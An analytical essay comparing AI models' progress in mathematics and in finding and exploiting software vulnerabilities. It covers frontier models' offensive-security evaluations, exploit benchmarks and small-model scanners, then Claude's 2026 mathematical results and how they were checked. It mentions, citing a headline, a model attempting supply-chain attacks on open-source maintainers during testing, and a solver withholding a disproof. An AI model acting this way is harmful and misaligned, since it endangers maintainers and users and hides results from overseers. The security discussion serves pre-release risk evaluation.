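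OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack against such systems when given only a general goal. In early August, the company announced that it could not rule out this level for its next major model, Astra. Around the same time, it published ten solutions to mathematical problems that had seen no major progress for at least a decade. Willison notes that these came from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, confirmed that the model was Critical, the first from the company to receive that rating.

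SecurityWeek reported that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, another test of turning known flaws into exploits, and found two unknown flaws during a separate evaluation. The perfect score is the weaker evidence. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the benchmark supplies the flaws and their fixes, and that OpenAI warned the model might have seen some of them in training. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

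Astra is a good example of what Chen had in mind, since the same general model made striking progress in mathematics and security within weeks. But this progress isn't evidence of a special connection between the two, because a new generation of models usually improves at many things at once.

The most direct test of Chen's inference would be to give security tasks to the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's June and August posts report results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and their security versions, but don't identify any of them as that model.

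### Why the abilities might go together

Finding a vulnerability and disproving a conjecture both require a long search in which most ideas fail. They also require exact reasoning, because one wrong assumption about what a program does can make an attack useless, just as one false lemma can invalidate a proof. In both tasks, the solver needs a reliable way to recognise failure, or it will stop at the first plausible answer.

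Finding a vulnerability is also logically similar to disproving a conjecture. A program is secure only if no input makes it misbehave, so one bad input shows that it is insecure. Similarly, a family of sets with few sums and few products refutes a conjecture about all large sets. Chen's comparison therefore fits the unit-distance and sum-product results, which are both counterexamples, better than it fits a proof that something holds in every case.

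The models' training also suggests that these abilities have a common cause. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, which emerged from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". OpenAI likewise had not trained its unit-distance model specifically for mathematics.

But training can also improve security skills separately. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored about one and a half times as high as GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, although OpenAI describes it as matching GPT-5.5's general intelligence. Some of that gain may come from fewer refusals. Either way, the higher score probably doesn't mean that GPT-5.5-Cyber is better at mathematics.

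#### Running an exploit and refereeing a proof

A solver can test an exploit by running it. Anthropic mostly looked for flaws that make a program misuse its memory, and software can detect that misuse automatically. Before Mythos, Opus 4.6 had reported 112 such flaws to Firefox, and all were real.

The sets in the sum-product counterexample are far too large to list, so nobody can test it by running a computation, and a referee has to check the argument. Some mathematical counterexamples are easier to test, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture, which needs only a short calculation.

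A solver can succeed by trying many times if its answers can be checked reliably. If only one attempt in 100 is correct, 500 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, and a perfect check will find it. At the same success rate, a referee who lets through 5% of flawed proofs will accept several times as many wrong proofs as right ones. A model can therefore be very productive at finding software vulnerabilities with a success rate that would make its prose proofs nearly worthless, which is a reason to doubt the inference from security to mathematics.

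Lean removes much of this difference if someone formalizes the proof and checks that the formal statement is the intended one. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses such a proof, which OpenAI's system produced for a problem that Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean formalization, but still needed time to digest it. A month earlier, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem without much progress.

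Security also involves questions that no automatic check can answer, such as how serious a flaw is. Professional reviewers examined 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89% of them.

#### Many targets or one

A search for vulnerabilities can succeed by finding any serious flaw, while an attempt on a conjecture has a single target, so a long list of vulnerabilities is limited evidence of mathematical ability. The OpenBSD search, with a budget of about $20,000, produced several dozen findings, while the best model in *FrontierMath Erdős* solved two problems. The models and tasks were different, so these results don't measure relative difficulty.

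### Do the scores rise together?

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. So a model that is good at one kind of task is usually good at others.

These figures are weak evidence about security in particular. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which describes its capability indexes for separate fields, notes that the group's general collection contains almost no security benchmarks, so it had to add 34 to build a security index. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined 23 security tasks and found that most separate strong models from weak ones along a single axis. This supports the idea of a general security ability but does not connect that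 ability with mathematics.

Epoch AI points out that comparing old models with new ones can also produce high correlations by itself. Suppose two abilities each rise by one point a month for two years, with models released at a steady rate. Each model's scores deviate from the trend by about two points, independently for the two abilities. The correlation across all the models is then about 0.92, even though a model that is above the trend in one ability is no more likely to be above it in the other.

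Chen's inference depends on those deviations. It requires a model that is surprisingly good at either mathematics or security to be surprisingly good at the other too, beyond the improvement in both that everyone expects from next year's model.

Older Claude models are evidence against this. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed a large set of benchmark results and found that one general factor explained about half the variation. A second, much weaker factor, at the edge of statistical significance, contrasted skill at agentic computer tasks with skill at mathematics and vision. The models with the most agentic skill relative to mathematics were all Claude models, which is why the factor is called "Claudiness".

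The author thinks this slightly favors a "contingent" explanation of general ability, in which models improve at many tasks because developers work on each of them, over a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability improves them all. Chen's inference works best if the deep explanation is right, because under the contingent one, a breakthrough in mathematics may mostly show what the developer has been working on.

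The gap had narrowed by the time of Mythos. In May, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 performed in mathematics within one point of their general level. In June, Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, ranked first on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, scoring 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the hardest. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported these scores, which came from a corrected version of the benchmark made after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems.

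So judging Claude's mathematical ability by its software skill would have overestimated it in 2025, but this worked for Mythos. Alpöge's tests are consistent with this, since Mythos also disproved the sharper unit distance conjecture and, as far as outsiders can tell, produced the sum-product proof.

GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview at developing exploits, yet GPT-5.5 Pro usually disproved the sum-product conjecture when Huang's prompt stated the answer. The security comparison didn't include the Pro version, so GPT-5.5 and Mythos may still differ in mathematics. But a model evidently didn't need a large lead in exploit development to find this proof.

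Refusals can also hide a connection between mathematical and security ability. On OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on the same model, completed 95%. Most of that gap reflects what OpenAI permits the models to do. A comparison of public models could therefore make a model that is strong at mathematics look poor at security only because it refused the requests.

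### Small models that were shown the code

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE questioned whether finding these flaws required a model like Mythos. He took flaws that Anthropic had publicized, isolated the relevant code and showed it to small, inexpensive models. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, recognized a serious flaw in FreeBSD. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model recovered the full reasoning, while another concluded that the code was secure.

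Isolating the code removes much of the difficulty, because a model would otherwise have to find the right few lines in a very large program. Fort acknowledges that the experiment does not show that small models can find and exploit the flaw by themselves. Telling a model to disprove the sum-product conjecture with the unit-distance method helps it in a similar way.

A second reply is that the small models raise false alarms. After Fort's post appeared, Chase Brower gave one of them the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. Only one model was right in all six of its runs.

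At that false-alarm rate, a scanner checking 1,000 pieces of code, of which one was flawed, would report about 667 problems, and only one would be real. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms than code that so closely resembles a known flaw. Still, a scanner needs to recognize sound code as well as find flaws. Similarly, a model that can prove true theorems may also "prove" false ones.

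Fort concludes that the surrounding system, which chooses where to look and filters the reports, matters more than the model. AISLE has since tried to answer the first objection in *System Over Model*, in which small models scanned whole codebases without being told where to look. They detected the FreeBSD flaw again and found new ones that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the confirmed flaws are still evidence.

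Fort's results strengthen Chen's original inference. If small models can find serious flaws with the right system around them, a model that can disprove a famous conjecture very likely can too. But this also makes finding flaws poor evidence that a model can prove theorems. Exploit development is better evidence, because Mythos Preview was much further ahead there and the small models did not reproduce its most inventive step.

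### Testing before release

Even a moderate link between mathematical ability and skill at finding vulnerabilities would give developers reason to test a model's security skills after it produces a surprising mathematical result. The tests take some time and computing, but skipping them could mean releasing a model that helps attackers. The developer should not assume that the previous model's security rating still applies.

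The security tests should use a budget comparable to the one that produced the mathematics. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so a short test could miss what a long run would find. Developers should also test a version that doesn't refuse security tasks, and include flaws discovered after its training, since older ones may be in its training data.

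Mathematical results can give early warning because they often come from models that are not yet public. If people at OpenAI knew about the unit-distance disproof in early April, they had at least six weeks to test that model's security skills before anyone outside the company heard of the result.

Conversely, a large improvement in a model's security skills is a reason to try it on open mathematical problems. This is usually less urgent, except in cryptography, where a new theorem or algorithm can itself expose a security flaw. Anthropic's July project on encryption methods, which used Mythos Preview, involved both mathematics and security.

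## Claude on problems nobody had solved

Some people who replied to Alpöge's June thread asked why Anthropic was not using Claude on open conjectures. Claude contributed to its first new result less than seven weeks later, and had contributed to four by early December.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first.

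According to Smithsonian Magazine, the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem to Alpöge, who ran Claude Fable 5 on it during the World Cup final on 19 July. Alpöge then posted a map in three dimensions. Writing s for 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

- s³z + y²s(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xs²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand, and several independent mathematicians confirmed the result. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case remained open.

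Unlike in the June test, nobody knew beforehand that the conjecture was false, so the choice of problem gave nothing away.

Mathematicians were less impressed by what the counterexample explains. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University thought it mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials". Mathew said one can check that it is correct, but would have liked an explanation of why it works.

### Two thirds of the zeta zeros

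The Riemann zeta function is zero at infinitely many points with real part between 0 and 1, and these zeros govern how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that they all lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2.

Before 2026, mathematicians had proved this only for a share of the zeros. Atle Selberg showed in 1942 that the share is positive, Norman Levinson raised it to a third in 1974, and Brian Conrey raised it to two fifths in 1989. The record in early August 2026 was 5/12, which Anthropic gives as 41.6%, and Claude raised it to 67.2%.

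#### The run

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of Claude that it started and instructed. The work used 31 million output tokens, over 200 times as many as one of Huang's sum-product trials.

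Anthropic also counted what the subagents did:

| Role | Subagents |
| --- | --- |
| Developed the key ideas | 2 |
| Contributed ideas to those two | 13 |
| Tried to develop new ideas but could not | 30 |
| Checked the arguments | 13 |
| Helped to write the first paper | 2 |

One of the two successful subagents left a record, which Anthropic published as *How the one-half result was found*. On the evening of 3 August, Sumner typed "c and then let's come up with more ideas and directions". The "c" apparently picked one option from a list, so Sumner steered the work somewhat as well as encouraging it. But Claude proposed the seven new directions itself and started subagents on four of them.

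The second direction used a matrix that can be computed from either the zeros or the primes. Claude hoped that counting its negative eigenvalues would give an upper limit on the number of zeros off the critical line. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix of this kind stretches space along perpendicular directions. After about fifty minutes, the subagent concluded that the count was zero in every range it could compute, so there was nothing to learn from it. An hour and a half later, it wrote out an argument that counted the positive eigenvalues instead.

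#### From one half to two thirds

For a range that contains N zeros, calculating with the primes shows that the eigenvalues of the matrix add up to about N and their squares to about 4N/3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at least N²/(4N/3) = 3N/4 of the eigenvalues must be positive.

The zeros give an upper bound on the number of positive eigenvalues. Each zero on the line accounts for at most one. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair also accounts for at most one. If a share s of the zeros is on the line, there are at most sN + (1 − s)N/2 positive eigenvalues. This bound is at least 3N/4 only if s is at least 1/2.

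The subagent tested the first step numerically. The bound on the share of positive eigenvalues was 0.766 and 0.762, then 0.757 higher up the line, approaching the predicted 0.75.

A second run the next morning reached two thirds by using the squares more carefully. Suppose first that the contributions of different zeros don't overlap. A simple zero on the line (one that is not a multiple zero) then gives an eigenvalue of 1, whose square is 1. A pair off the line adds 2 to the sum of the eigenvalues, but one of its two eigenvalues is negative. The other must therefore exceed 2, and its square exceeds 4. A double zero on the line gives an eigenvalue of 2, with square 4. So every zero that isn't both simple and on the line costs at least 2 in the sum of squares. If s is now the share of simple zeros on the line,

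s + 2(1 − s) ≤ 4/3,

and s is at least 2/3.

The contributions in fact overlap, but the central lemma of *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) is an inequality showing that the conclusion still holds. Its proof takes about half a page of linear algebra. A better choice of test functions lowers 4/3 to 1.3275, which gives the final figure of 67.25%.

Most of the ingredients already existed. Hugh Montgomery did the calculation with primes in 1973, but he needed the Riemann hypothesis to interpret it. Farzad Aryan and then four other mathematicians extended the calculation so that it no longer needed the hypothesis. Two of the four, Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya, identified the remaining obstacle and asked what would follow without it. Enrico Bombieri had connected negative eigenvalues with pairs off the line in 2000. Claude's contribution was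 to combine the count of positive eigenvalues with the sum of squares.

The method cannot go much further. Claude puts the limit for arguments that use the same information at about 68.2%. Its inputs also hold for related functions that have zeros off the critical line, so they cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis by themselves.

#### Doubts and checks

The subagent listed the ways its result might be wrong and ranked "Too strong to be new" first. It returned the result as "PARTIAL" and asked for referees. The main instance reacted with "my prior is that it's wrong".

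The solver that withheld its sum-product disproof had reasoned in much the same way. In August, however, the doubt led to more checking instead of a verdict. Subagents reviewed the proofs, looked for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers to see whether someone had already found it. This was the right response to the subagent's first listed doubt. That subagent had made no web searches and had cited the literature from its brief, its files and memory.

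Crediting everyone properly is harder than looking for an earlier proof. Anthropic's updated post mentions Aryan, whom the revised paper credits with first proving the identity behind the prime calculation, but an earlier version did not.

Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another mathematician at Anthropic, studied the proof and derived the argument independently. Conrey and Goldston then read the paper at short notice. They were unusually good choices because Conrey had held the record for the share of zeros on the line and Goldston had helped pose the question Claude answered.

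Claude also produced, with Eric Easley of Anthropic, a Lean proof of the main theorems without extra assumptions. The 68.2% ceiling is less certain because its proof depends partly on numerical calculations that Lean's core checker did not verify.

Anthropic published the number of failed ideas, the token count and long transcripts for this run, far more than Alpöge had published about the June run. The subagent's transcript omits the model's private reasoning, and Claude wrote the explanatory notes afterwards. People outside Anthropic can still follow the idea from an abandoned plan to a theorem, which they can't do for the sum-product proof.

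### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge published a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function but describe primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number.

The proof came out in an unusual form, as a four-page note with Lean code and no mathematical paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026). Alpöge said that a full written argument would be extremely long and that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics (The Straits Times, *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle*, 2026). Conrey told AFP, the newspaper's news agency, that he hadn't seen the result coming and that no human had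 been about to find it.

Alpöge's admission would normally be a reason to distrust a proof. Here the checking did not depend on anyone understanding the argument. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
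2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement and not a similar one.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. The checks ran on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

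Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second checker accepted the nearly 1.5 million declarations the theorems depend on.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude rewrote the original 17 million lines as about 76,000, and the short version passed the same kinds of test. Understanding the argument took longer. Rubinstein's guide, written with Claude and two other AI systems, had grown to 265 pages by 22 November, but it still reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. The Lean code contains those steps, but not in a form that a mathematician could read.

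### The invariant subspace problem

A Hilbert space is a version of ordinary space, with lengths and angles, that can have infinitely many dimensions. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space into itself.

The answer to the invariant subspace problem is yes in finitely many dimensions. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every complex linear transformation in this setting has an eigenvector and maps the line through that vector into itself. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators without nontrivial closed invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but angles need not be defined. The problem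 remained open for Hilbert spaces.

On 2 December, Anthropic released a counterexample that an internal research model had found. The paper is signed by Claude and is five pages long. Antipov (2026) put its length in the headline, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

The Lean files have 3,753 lines, so outsiders could examine them much more easily than the Riemann proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) first checked that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, since counterexamples on Banach spaces had been known for forty years. Three separate checkers then accepted the proof.

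The auditors also deleted the word "closed" from the statement and confirmed that the proof no longer worked, as it should not, because the altered statement is false. For any nonzero vector v, the finite linear combinations of v, Tv, T²v, ... form a subspace that the operator T maps into itself. This subspace can't be the whole space, because the finite linear combinations of a sequence of vectors never fill an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. If the proof had still passed after the deletion, the formalization would have been faulty.

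The result contradicts two preprints from 2023, one of them by Enflo, which claimed that every operator on a separable Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. Within days of the release, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a readable account of Claude's construction. This proof took far less time to explain than the one from November.

### Who gets the credit

| Month | Result | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
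| June | Sum-product | Alpöge: Claude resolved it "autonomously"; the paper names no author |
| July | Jacobian | Alpöge thanks Mathew for the question and "fable for working" |
| August | Zeta zeros | Paper signed by Claude; Sumner "guided the investigation" |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge found it "working with Claude" |
| December | Invariant subspace | Paper signed by Claude; researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation |

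The wording does not shift credit steadily toward Claude or away from it. Claude was already named as an author on papers in August, while the more modest phrase "working with Claude" was used for the most famous result. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, told AFP that the exchanges Alpöge described in November showed AI working "more like a tool". The more modest wording may therefore reflect a way of working in which a number theorist took a larger part.

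Anthropic has also used "autonomously" to describe work that involved some human guidance. In a project that began in August, Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic writes that Claude ran "largely autonomously" for eleven days. People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, but they occasionally commented on priorities. If "autonomously" meant the same thing in June, people gave Claude no hints about lemmas but may occasionally have suggested where to look. The June claim doesn't include the word "largely", so Alpöge may have meant something stricter.

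The August paper is the most informative about who did what. It credits Claude with both the argument and its verification, while Furman and Alpöge take responsibility for communicating the result and for any remaining errors. The acknowledgements call Sumner "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author", although Anthropic's post describes his messages as mostly encouragement. Both descriptions can be fair, because the run would have ended after 650 failures without his insistence.

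An author normally receives the credit and answers for the mistakes. A model can't answer for mistakes in any useful sense, so the August paper gives Claude the credit and its human colleagues the responsibility. In November, Alpöge put his own name to a proof he did not fully understand, which was reasonable only because the proof could be checked in Lean.

### What June predicted

The sum-product proof showed that Claude could combine known methods into a counterexample when given a suitable problem. It was reasonable to infer that some open conjectures would be disproved the same way, especially those that experts had mostly tried to prove.

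The Jacobian result confirmed this within weeks, and the invariant subspace result is another counterexample. The zeta-zero theorem also combines methods already in the literature, though it is not a counterexample. A sceptic who dismissed the June result because Claude had only repeated a known disproof would have underestimated these later results.

The Riemann hypothesis differs because it needed a proof rather than a counterexample. An eight-page re-derivation in June gave little reason to expect a proof by November, and even specialists were surprised. Anthropic's August forecast covered only one set of techniques, not what Claude might achieve with others, so it was narrower than it may have sounded.

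The model also changed. The June proof probably came from a Mythos model, July's from Fable 5, and those of August and December from unreleased research versions. The later results therefore don't show what the June model could have done if Alpöge had given it open problems instead. The June result is better understood as a minimum, since later results would probably be at least as good.

### How often it works

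Four successes on famous problems are little help in estimating the success rate without the number of attempts. Anthropic's August post gives the number of failed ideas on one problem but not how many other open problems Claude had tried. Evaluations that count failures on a whole set of problems are more useful here, and the three from 2026 described earlier give very different rates. The best model on *FrontierMath Erdős* solved 3% of the problems, and the model that Khaitan and colleagues tested solved 10%. In Jenne and colleagues' random sample, about half of the conjectures ended in an answer that passed a model's review.

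The samples are small, so the true rate could plausibly be from below 1% to about 10% for 2 successes in 68, and from 5% to 19% for 9 in 87. Even so, the first two rates are far below the third. Recent conjectures are often easier than problems that have resisted experts for decades, and the standard of proof also differed.

None of these rates applies directly to Claude's famous results, which came from different models with different budgets. But at a rate of 3%, a laboratory would expect four successes from about 136 problems. The announcements are consistent with that, and also with a much better model than the ones in these studies getting four successes from a handful of attempts.

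A model's success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Sumner asked Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude produced a theorem about two thirds of the zeros. *FrontierMath Erdős* would score that run as a failure because the target was still open at the end, while a list of new theorems would include the result. If any publishable by-product counts, the success rate will be higher than the rate at which a model solves the problems people give it.
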